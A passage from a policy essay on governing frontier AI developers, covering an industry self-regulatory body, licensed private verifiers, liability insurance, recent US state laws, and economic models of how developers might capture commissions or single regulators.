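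The reply is partly convincing, because a published draft with a comment period is easier to challenge than a private meeting with a senator. But it is too hopeful to say that the drafts would replace such meetings. Developers would still meet senators, and they would have a new agency to lobby as well.

The number of seats developers hold also affects how easily they can win a vote. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, each with its own seat. Independent directors would then need 13 seats on a board of 25 to have a majority of one, and developers who agreed on a question would need only one independent vote to win. If the developers instead shared four seats on a board of 13, they would need three of the nine independents. Both boards have an "independent majority", so a legislator can learn very little from that phrase about how well a board would resist the developers.

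Funding would also be more concentrated than at FINRA. A dozen developers paying equal shares would each supply about 8% of the budget, and three founders splitting it equally would each supply a third. Compulsory fees would make this concentration less dangerous, because a developer couldn't withhold them after a vote it disliked, but SAFA's members could presumably leave and stop paying.

Several inexpensive changes would make drift less likely, though none guarantees independence. The supervising agency or another public body could choose the independent directors itself instead of approving the board's nominees. The directors could serve one long term and accept limits on later jobs, for the same reasons as members of a commission. They also need a few engineers who answer only to them. This last change probably matters most, because a sceptical director could then have the test rerun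 at 50 instead of relying on whoever drafted the rule.

### Whether incumbents would shut out small laboratories

Other critics fear that the largest developers will write rules only they can afford to follow. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to who would write them. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

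Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of complying with safety rules is not a serious barrier. He would also set the membership thresholds high enough to leave out new companies. Potential competitors could object to a draft rule before the agency approved it.

This deals well with a rival that is training models at the frontier, since a company that can spend $2 billion on computing can spend $20 million on tests. It deals less well with a developer that reaches the same capability later and more cheaply. If a model that cost $2 billion in one year costs $50 million to match a few years later, the same $20 million of testing rises from 1% of the model's cost to 40%. These figures are invented. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue would help the later developer only until the body lowered them or replaced them with a capability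 threshold. SAFA's planners apparently have a capability threshold in mind, which makes sense for safety because a cheap model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous as an expensive one.

Some rules could hurt open-source developers regardless of what compliance costs. Thomas wants the body to be able to suspend a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model would therefore cost SAFA's founders almost nothing, but it would end open release of any model it covered. The rule might still be right if such a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. Even then, the founders would profit from it, like Yandle's bootleggers, so we shouldn't expect them to be the best judges of which models it should cover.

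A public supervisor would be most useful here. It could ask the body to show why a cheaper rule would not reduce the risk as much, and reject the proposed rule if the answer was poor. Without a supervisor, rivals have to rely on antitrust law. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that someone has already sued over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI down. The threat of a lawsuit may discourage SAFA from shutting out competitors. But it may also discourage SAFA from adopting any standard strict enough to delay a release, because a court could find it hard to tell a safety agreement from an agreement not to compete.

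## The case for licensed private verifiers

SAFA would be a single body that answers to the companies it judges. Other reformers want governments to license several private verifiers and let them compete for developers' business. They expect a developer to find it harder to capture several verifiers than one regulator. Whether they are right depends mostly on who chooses the verifier and who pays it.

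### How a regulatory market works

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of this idea, which the two first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield had set out the general model in an earlier book, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal like "safe" into a usable test. Industry standards organisations have more of that skill, but many AI standards involve political choices, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress, and voters cannot remove the engineers who make those choices.

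In a regulatory market, the government makes the political choices and private regulators work out the methods:

1. The government sets an outcome, which can be a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
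4. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

A private regulator could write rules and fine developers that break them, or it could build software that monitors developers' models. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that. They also hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into safety testing.

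In one of their examples, which is close to the pathogen test, the government would ask for high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for people outside governments to produce certain toxins. A group of experts at the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence, and each private regulator would design its own tests. One might allow a model ten attempts at each question and another only three. Both could keep their licences unless the experts could tell that three attempts missed dangerous models.

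### Ball's opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme, in which a government commission would license the private bodies. Each body would publish its own technical standards and audit its developers once a year. Dean Ball was at the time a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers under the name independent verification organisations (IVOs).

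In return for joining, a developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for a wrong) when someone else misuses its model. If a customer made a pathogen with a certified model, the victims couldn't sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm caused by a model that escaped from the developer's own computers. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

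Ball offers developers this much protection because telephone and electricity companies aren't held liable for crimes their customers commit, and he thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. But the developers with the most to fear from lawsuits will value this protection most, so they will have the strongest reason to look for a verifier that grants it easily.

### Why several bodies might resist capture

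Ball objects to a single government regulator partly because it would have a monopoly. He worries that developers could capture it, but also that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens could lobby it for rules that protect their jobs. If several private bodies each wrote their own standards, winning over one would not give a lobby control of the whole industry.

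Hadfield and Clark add that competing regulators have a reason to expose each other's cheating. The government would also get information from several sources, and might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

That last advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, where there may be only half a dozen large developers to watch. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that a market with two or three developers could support competing regulators. Having few clients also makes a verifier more dependent on each of them. If ten regulators share 1,000 companies equally, a regulator loses 1% of its business when a company leaves. If five verifiers share six developers, most verifiers have one client and would lose all their business if it left.

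Rivals may not catch much cheating either. Verifiers rarely see the confidential tests that other verifiers run, and a verifier that accused a rival of being soft would also be criticising a developer it might want as a client.

Ball has a more direct answer to verifiers that compete by being lenient. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its legal protection. A careful developer would avoid a lax body, because it could lose its own protection after another client's disaster. But this penalty becomes harder to use as more developers join the same body. If four of the six largest developers shared one verifier, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and all four would lobby against it. Smaller penalties, such as fining the verifier or barring it from taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

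### What the game model shows

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. Players in the model gradually copy whoever is doing best, and a regulator can be of high or low quality. In the main example, high quality costs 1 and lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Low quality costs nothing, and the regulator catches nobody. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to work safely.

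Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch discourages good regulation. Companies learn to behave well under a good regulator, which then has nobody to catch and loses what it spent. A bad regulator spends nothing and breaks even. Over time, regulators stop trying and companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying all regulators and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. Let *g* be the payment, *c* the extra cost of high quality, and *p* the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. High quality is then the better choice if

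*g* > *c* / (1 − *p*²).

*p* is squared because companies compete in pairs, and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe. In the example, *c* is 1 and *p* is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose companies behave safely ends up 0.2 ahead. A bad one lets unsafe companies through, loses the payment and ends up with nothing.

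In the simulations, this scheme led many but not all regulators to invest in quality when the risks were high enough to justify caution but companies would otherwise have ignored them. It also slowed some companies whose work carried little risk.

This is useful advice about how to pay verifiers, but it doesn't show that a market of verifiers resists capture. The model matches companies with regulators, so no company can shop for a lenient one, and the reward that separates good regulators from bad comes from the government.

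In the example, the good regulator is only 0.2 ahead, so if a reputation for leniency brought a bad regulator extra developer fees worth 0.3, the bad regulator would earn more. The government could offer a larger payment, but it would still need to discover what the regulators had missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires a government able to monitor AI companies itself.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

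Under most current proposals, as under the White House accord on auditors, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to accept lower safety standards.

Competition among verifiers can make capture worse, because a developer needs only one that will pass its model. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each independently has a 20% chance of being lenient. Letting a developer choose among them, instead of assigning it one, raises the chance that it has access to a lenient verifier from 20% to 67%. Licensing more verifiers would raise that chance further.

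Supporters of IVOs often point to other industries that rely on outside checks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on IVOs, notes that Boeing isn't the only judge of whether its planes can fly, and that public companies don't sign off on their own accounts. But Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and public companies generally choose and pay their auditors. These comparisons support outside checks, but they aren't good arguments for letting developers hire the checker.

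Credit ratings are the best-known example of this arrangement failing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that turned mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value.

Hadfield and Clark see this mainly as a failure of oversight. The agencies were legally shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Better supervision might well have helped, but the agencies would still have depended on the banks for fees. Since both problems existed at once, the crisis can't show how much each mattered.

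### The experiment in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Many factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator tried a different system on about half of 473 factories for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

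In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

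Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Honest reports probably did more good where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. Still, the trial is strong evidence that private auditors can do honest work if the firms they audit don't control their income. Letting AI developers control their auditors' income would probably create a harmful conflict of interest too.

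A government could copy most of this system. It could collect fees from developers and use them to pay a verifier drawn by lot for each model. Public testers at a body like CAISSI could repeat part of the work. If a verifier ran the pathogen test 4,000 times, repeating a few hundred runs would show whether the reported score was roughly right. The testers should also give the model more attempts or better tools, because a verifier can report an accurate score on a test that is too easy.

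There are two difficulties. First, a model's abilities are harder to re-measure than pollution. A technician can re-measure pollution by visiting the factory with an instrument, but an AI tester needs access to the developer's model, with the same tools and safeguards that the verifier had. The law would have to guarantee this access. Second, a verifier assigned to a developer this year may want a consulting contract from it next year, so the rules should ban such contracts for some time after an audit.

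Random assignment would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve testing. But the government could have verifiers compete on accuracy instead, by giving more work to those whose results held up when public testers checked them and less to those that kept missing problems. Anthropic's framework suggests random assignment only for high-stakes cases, but random assignment would make more sense as the normal rule.

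### Compulsory insurance instead

AI Frontiers' essay instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. If an insurer passes a model that then causes harm, the insurer has to pay, so it has a reason to test carefully. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that charged too little for a risky model would lose money.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has little reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street does, because it would pay for every house that burned. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers might pay for safety research that they could all use.

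The argument works best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to pay for, and it works badly for an engineered pathogen. Suppose an insurance policy covers up to $1 billion in damage, but the pathogen would cause $100 billion. If raising the threshold from 50 to 70 increases the yearly chance of such an outbreak from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected cost to the public rises by $100 million a year. The insurer's expected cost rises by only $1 million, so it has little reason to insist on 50. An insurer can also misjudge a risk for years before a rare disaster exposes the mistake. The insurer AIG had its own money at stake when it sold protection on mortgage securities before 2008, and it still needed a government rescue.

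Insurers don't seem eager to take on this role. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policies that exclude AI. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and the private market can't absorb a catastrophe that produces many claims at once. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and preparations for a government backstop like the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop would make insurance possible, but it would also shift the largest losses to taxpayers, which would give insurers less reason to be strict about those risks.

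CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, and licensing can work alongside insurance. An insurer could use a verifier's report to set its price, and the public could learn something from a developer with a good certificate but a high premium. However, Ball's version would undermine insurance by blocking many of the claims that insurers would otherwise pay. A legislature that wants insurers to act as a check on developers should leave developers open to those claims.

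### The laws so far

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. It succeeds the draft Great American AI Act. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Developers couldn't opt out, but they would typically still choose and pay the verifier.

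In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, groups Illinois with California and New York as states whose transparency laws require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Fathom objects that publication leaves developers "grading their own homework".

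The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the California bill became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also announced that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. AI Frontiers, however, says that the bill failed.

The final law does not include the protection from lawsuits that AI Frontiers describes. The January version of the bill, for which Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed Fathom as the source, would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law instead gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO.

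Under *SB 813* as the governor signed it (GovBuddy, 2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is safer than Ball's approach, because a jury can hear both that a developer passed an audit and who paid for it.

The law only partly addresses the conflict of interest. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year after a bad one. The ability to replace auditors was also the Gujarat factories' main source of power over them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

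California will also find it hard to tell which IVOs are lenient. Each must send the state an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require the report to include how many models the IVO tested or how many passed. The agency will mainly judge IVOs on their expertise and independence, whereas Hadfield and Clark would license them on results. If the agency can add conditions when it writes its criteria, it should ask every IVO for its pass rate and have someone else repeat a sample of its tests.

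## Is a committee harder to capture than one official?

Defenders of commissions think five people are harder for a developer to win over than one, while Sitaraman and Dobkin suspect they may be easier. Both sides rely mostly on intuition and examples. Economists have modelled the problem, and their answers depend heavily on details that both sides mostly leave out, such as whether the developer can see how each member voted.

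### When a majority vote protects

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning over any official it approaches, and its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the others. It will capture a single-head agency 30% of the time. To control a five-member commission, it needs at least three members. If *p* is its chance with each member, its chance of getting three or more is

10 × *p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5 × *p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

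The three terms are the probabilities that the developer captures exactly three members, exactly four, and all five. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four members out of five. When *p* is 0.3, the terms are about 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, so the developer captures the commission only 16% of the time. When *p* is 0.6, they are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the developer captures the commission 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single head.

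A commission's advantage over a single official reverses when *p* passes one half, because the commission decides by majority vote. If most officials would resist the developer, the honest members will usually outvote the captured ones, and the opposite happens if most would give in. At exactly one half, a commission is as easy to capture as one person. Adding members strengthens both effects, so a commission of nine is captured 10% of the time when *p* is 0.3 and 73% of the time when *p* is 0.6. The Marquis de Condorcet used the same mathematics in his 18th-century argument for juries.

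The same arithmetic shows why a commission should require four votes to relax a threshold but not to tighten one. If *p* is 0.3, a developer would have the four votes needed to relax a threshold only 3% of the time. But if tightening also took four votes, the developer could block it with two members, and it would have at least two 47% of the time.

These figures assume that members are captured independently, which is optimistic if they all trained in the same laboratories and hope for the same jobs. Suppose that half the time either all five are captured or none are, with the same 30% chance as a single official, and the rest of the time they are independent. The commission's chance of capture is then the average of 30% and 16%, or 23%, so a shared background removes about half of its advantage over a single official.

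The comparison also assumes that the developer is as likely to capture a commissioner as a director. Sitaraman and Dobkin doubt this, because fewer people notice who fills a commission's fourth seat than who becomes director. If a director has a 30% chance of being captured, a commission of five independent members loses its whole advantage once each member's chance reaches 39%, or 36% with the shared background. Both thresholds are close to 30%, and nobody has measured the actual difference between commissioners and directors.

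### Winning a vote for almost nothing

In this calculation, officials are captured at random, but a real developer can choose whom to approach and what to promise. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a well-designed promise can make a committee far cheaper to bribe than one person.

Suppose an AI commission of three is voting on whether to raise the pathogen threshold from 50 to 70. All three members oppose the change, and each would mind it as much as losing $100,000. The developer privately promises each of them $10 for a vote in favour, plus another $100,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. One member's position then looks like this:

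| How the other two vote | If she votes against | If she votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Both against | $0 | +$10 |
| One each way | $0 | +$10 (she loses $100,000 and receives $100,010) |
| Both in favour | −$100,000 | −$99,990 |

Each member is $10 better off voting in favour, whatever the others do, so the change passes 3–0. Since it would have passed without any one of their votes, no vote was decisive and the developer owes only $30. A single director who felt the same way would have wanted $100,000.

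The commissioners together end up almost $300,000 worse off, and this could happen even if the change were worth only $1,000 to the developer. They can all agree beforehand to vote against the change, but each still gains by breaking the agreement unless they can enforce it. Dal Bó suggests that a disciplined political party could enforce it, which is a point in favour of the party loyalty that critics of commissions complain about.

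The trick works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity. Requiring four votes out of five to relax a threshold doesn't stop it, because no single vote is decisive if all five members vote in favour. The requirement does help if one member would never take the money. The developer then needs all four of the others, so each of their votes is decisive and the developer has to pay each of them in full.

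### What a secret ballot would cost

The developer has to see how each member voted to know whose vote was decisive. If votes are secret, it can only promise to pay when the change passes. It then has to compensate two of the three members fully, which costs $200,000, twice as much as compensating a single director.

That seems a strong argument for secret ballots, but secrecy also protects members from the public. Dal Bó compares the two effects by adding a personal cost to voting the wrong way, such as losing one's post. Let *L* be what each member loses if the change passes, and *A* what a member loses when the public holds them accountable. For a committee of three, capture costs:

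- the smaller of 3*A* and 2(*L* + *A*) if votes are public;
- 2(*L* + *A*) if votes are secret.

With public votes, the developer can aim for a unanimous result. No single vote is then decisive, so it only has to cover *A* for each member. Or it can buy just two votes, but both are then decisive, so it has to cover *L* as well. With secret votes, the public can't tell who favoured the change and may replace everyone if it passes. Members therefore expect to lose both *A* and *L*, and the developer has to compensate two of them for the total.

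If *L* is $100,000 and *A* is $20,000, the developer can win for $60,000 when votes are public but must pay $240,000 when they are secret. If *A* is $250,000, the developer pays $700,000 either way. Secrecy stops helping once *A* is at least twice *L*. Public votes then have the advantage, because the public can remove members who sided with the developer and keep the others. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure on individual members is strong and comes from well-informed people.

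An AI commission may not meet that condition. The president, not the public, decides whether most American commissioners keep their jobs, and a president who wants lenient rules might reward a vote for 70. *A* would then be negative in the model, and disclosing commissioners' votes would make capture even easier.

Even so, a secret ballot seems like a bad choice for an AI commission. It would rule out signed dissents, which are the best sign legislators and courts have that a compromise was bad. It might not even keep the votes secret, since members, aides and lawyers all work on the same draft, and anyone who learns that a vote was 5–0 knows how everybody voted. If the developer could find out how members voted and the public couldn't, the developer could still pressure members over their votes, and the public would be unable to hold them accountable.

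Dal Bó's other remedy seems more promising. Members could first vote in secret on whether the main decision must be unanimous. If all three must agree to require unanimity, the developer can prevent it by paying one member $100,000. If any one member can require it, the developer has to pay all three, for a total of $300,000. This second rule would give every member a veto, which would paralyse a commission if it applied to everything. It would be more reasonable if it applied only to relaxing a safety threshold, though a member friendly to one developer could also use it to keep an obsolete and expensive test that hurts a rival.

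### Committees that are expensive to buy

Under other assumptions, extra members do make capture more expensive. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models a committee in which votes are secret, a project needs unanimous approval, and an outsider doesn't know which members are easiest to bribe. The outsider therefore has to offer every member enough to have a good chance of swaying the most stubborn one. If the committee is large enough, bribery costs more than it is worth, even when the extra members know nothing the first one didn't.

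Name-Correa and Yildirim also calculate how large the committee has to be, which depends on how easily bribes sway the average member and how much the outsider stands to gain, relative to how good or bad the project could be for society. In one of their examples, three widely varying members are enough under conditions that would require nine identical ones. A varied group is more likely to include somebody who is very hard to bribe, and that person decides the result when the vote must be unanimous.

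They find two other ways to make a committee harder to capture. An organisation can keep the members' names secret, as academic journals do with reviewers, or it can require anyone who votes in favour to justify the vote in a laborious report. An AI commission can't keep its members' names secret, but it could withhold the names of the outside experts reviewing a particular test.

Requiring a unanimous vote works well for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, since the model stays off the market if the members disagree. But it works very badly for adopting a new safety rule, because a developer that prefers no rule has to capture only one member to block it.

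The conditional promise in Dal Bó's model is also rather complicated, and a developer may not need it. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes that an outsider can only offer a flat payment for a vote, and that members don't know how strongly their colleagues object. In the pathogen example, each of three commissioners might value avoiding the change at any amount up to $100,000, with all amounts equally likely. The developer wants to be certain of winning.

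A developer that pays only two of the three commissioners has to offer each of them $100,000, or $200,000 in total. If it makes an offer to all three, just under $30,000 each is enough. A commissioner who expects both colleagues to accept knows that her own vote probably won't matter, so she will accept much less for it. To find the figure, suppose that a commissioner accepts if she would pay less than a fraction *v* of $100,000 to avoid the change. Her vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has a probability of 2*v*(1 − *v*). A commissioner exactly at the cutoff therefore expects to lose *v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) of $100,000. This fraction is highest when *v* is two-thirds, where it equals 8/27. Any offer slightly above 8/27 of $100,000 gets all three to accept, for a total of about $89,000.

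By the same reasoning, a developer would have to offer a single director $100,000 to be sure of success. So under these assumptions, a commission of three costs slightly less to capture than one person. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that if the committee's size and the number of votes needed both double, the cost of capture less than doubles. But raising only the number of votes needed makes capture more expensive, at least where a measure already needs more than half the votes.

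### When somebody bids against the developer

All these models have only one buyer. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) considers two, and assumes that the losing buyer always gets a last chance to win members back. The first buyer will then often want more than a bare majority.

For example, suppose that five commissioners don't mind which way they vote and that an opponent would spend up to $60,000 to stop a change to the threshold. The developer makes its offers first:

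| Members the developer pays | Members the opponent must win back | Developer's payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| 4 | 2 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| 5 | 3 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The developer does best by paying every commissioner. A single director would cost it $60,000, because it would only have to match the opponent's budget once. The commission costs two-thirds more. Adding members would raise the price further, but never above $120,000, twice the director's price. Doubling the opponent's budget would double the price for a commission of any size. Without an opponent, the developer could buy these indifferent commissioners for almost nothing. A legislature that wants to make capture expensive may therefore gain more by funding an opponent than by adding seats.

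Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, had to correct one of their formal results by adding an assumption. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, had volunteers play the game and found that buyers formed oversized majorities, as the model mainly predicts. The model predicted less well when both buyers moved at once. Simultaneous moves are probably closer to how companies and their critics lobby a regulator, since neither side waits for the other to finish.

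### Two regulators instead of one

A legislature can also divide the work among several regulators, instead of dividing votes among the members of one committee. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and information among self-interested regulators can make capture harder. Each regulator then knows only some of the facts about a developer, so it can overlook less in return for a favour than a single regulator who knows them all.

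One office might hold the results of the pathogen test while another holds the developer's records of how customers use the model. If the test result is lenient but the records show people getting around the safeguards, the office with the records can expose the problem. The developer would have to win over both offices, and neither could guarantee the other's silence. Laffont and Martimort show this only for corrupt offers that a firm would accept whatever its private circumstances, so it doesn't hold in general.

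Moss and Carpenter raise a practical objection, drawn from McCarty's work on complex industries. If regulators favour an industry because they lack expertise, dividing them may leave each part even more dependent on the industry's help. CAISSI would clearly be at risk, because splitting its $10 million budget would create two offices that could each afford half as many engineers, and both might have to ask developers for free computing power.

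Still, two offices that run their own tests provide two sources of information, which a single commission can't provide by adding votes. The Council on Foreign Relations plan, which separates specifications, infrastructure and evaluation, gets some of this benefit only if each part has enough money to check the others.

### Influence without bribes

Few people expect AI developers to bribe commissioners with cash. Moss and Carpenter think explicit purchases of influence are probably the exception in the United States, and that unspoken bargains over donations and later jobs are more typical. So it matters how well models of bribery describe these unspoken bargains.

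De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may prefer offering officials future jobs to paying them bribes. Officials can see the firm hiring people who were lenient, which reassures them that leniency will be rewarded, while a hidden bribe gives the next official no such reassurance. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that a flat ban on later industry jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids such jobs depending on what the official reported.

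However, a job is a much vaguer reward than the promise in Dal Bó's example, because a developer can't easily tell a commissioner that she will get a post only if her vote is decisive. Still, one job can tempt several people. If a developer hires a former commissioner every few years, all five members have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though it will pay only one salary. A director has no colleagues competing for the same job, so the developer might have to promise one outright. If that is right, it could cost a developer less to influence a commission through job prospects than to influence a single director, even without promises that depend on a decisive vote.

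The models cover influence through information much less. If all five members rely on the same misleading test result, either all of them are swayed or none are, every time instead of half the time, so the risk in the probability example rises from 23% back to 30%. Neither a unanimity rule nor a secret ballot would help, because nobody would be voting against their own judgement. Agenda-setting works in much the same way.

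A shared outlook may be an even worse problem. On some technical questions, most people qualified to serve on an AI commission may see things as developers do, perhaps because they learned the subject at those companies. If so, *p* is above one half on those questions, and a larger commission would be more likely to side with the developers than a single official would. Appointing one official known for independence might then be safer than appointing five typical experts. Moss and Carpenter mention another remedy, James Kwak's proposal to give an agency an independent "devil's advocate" to argue the other side.

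Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture could explain American data in which some interest groups received benefits worth, on average, around 10,000 times what they spent on influence. The data could also have other explanations. Companies might spend little because they don't need to buy influence over officials who already agree with them or rely on their information.

### What real agencies can show

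We can't learn from these models how large *p* is or how alike commissioners are. We might learn this by comparing real agencies, but good evidence on capture is scarce. Dal Bó said so in his 2006 review, and Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true several years later.

Individual cases support both answers. Barkow thinks industry dominated the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had several members. Boeing deceived the FAA, which had one head. Two agencies chosen because something went wrong can't show which design fails more often.

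Bergman and Fredén's comparison of telecoms regulators comes closer to an answer because it includes agencies that had no scandal. But it measures capture by broadband take-up, which is too indirect to settle the question.

Dal Bó compares five central banks to see whether their choice between secret and public votes fits his theory. At the time, the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank kept votes secret, and their board members represented regions or countries that might press them to favour local interests. The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve published votes and faced less of this risk. The pattern fits the theory, but five banks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as national tradition. All five also decide by committee, so the comparison can't show whether a committee is harder to capture than one official.

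American state utility commissions look like a better place to test whether the number of members affects capture, since many states regulate similar electricity companies and publish the prices they allow. A researcher could compare the profits that commissions of different sizes permit, after adjusting for fuel costs and the age of the power stations. But nearly all of these commissions have several members, commonly three or five, so the comparison would provide little evidence about single officials. Some states also elect their commissioners while others appoint them, which could easily affect profits more than two extra seats would. States usually put insurance under one commissioner, but comparing insurance with electricity would mix up the effect of having a single official with differences between the two industries.

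The hardest problem in comparing commissions with single-headed agencies is that legislators choose an agency's structure for a reason. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) lists several possible motives, including serving the public, avoiding blame, helping donors and protecting a policy from the next legislature. Suppose commissions reduce the risk of capture by 10 percentage points, but legislators create them for industries where the risk is 20 points higher to begin with. A simple comparison would then show a risk 10 points higher under commissions. The bias could also run the other way, if powerful industries persuade legislators to give them whichever structure they find easier to influence.

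### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would have to randomly assign decisions to either one official or several. No legislature will choose at random who runs its AI regulator, but a standards body could randomize small technical decisions, such as whether a developer may make fewer attempts at each test question or use its own scoring software. One official would decide half of the cases, and a panel of five from the same pool of staff would decide the rest.

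Before each decision, independent testers with full access to the model would work out the right answer and seal it. Researchers could then count how often the official and the panels were more lenient than the sealed answer, and how often they were stricter. Honest mistakes should occur in both directions, whereas capture should produce more errors in the developer's favour, especially when the developer has a lot at stake.

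The study should also vary the number of information sources. Half of the officials and half of the panels would get a single staff memo, and the others would get separate reports from two teams that had each tested the model. This would show whether a panel's advantage, if it has one, comes from having more people or more sources.

If the true figures were 30% for one official and 16% for a panel, the study would need about 150 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a shared background raised the panel's figure to 23%, the study would need about 650 of each. No AI body makes that many decisions in a year, so several would have to take part, perhaps together with drug or aviation regulators.

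Developers may not bother to lobby over small decisions, so researchers should also look at important votes on existing commissions. Deaths and sudden illnesses sometimes leave a commission short of members for reasons unrelated to the industry it regulates. Researchers could collect these cases from many agencies and compare the decisions made just before and just after each vacancy. They would have to allow for the missing member's views, and very few vacancies leave only one person in charge.

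## Does giving outsiders seats change the standards?

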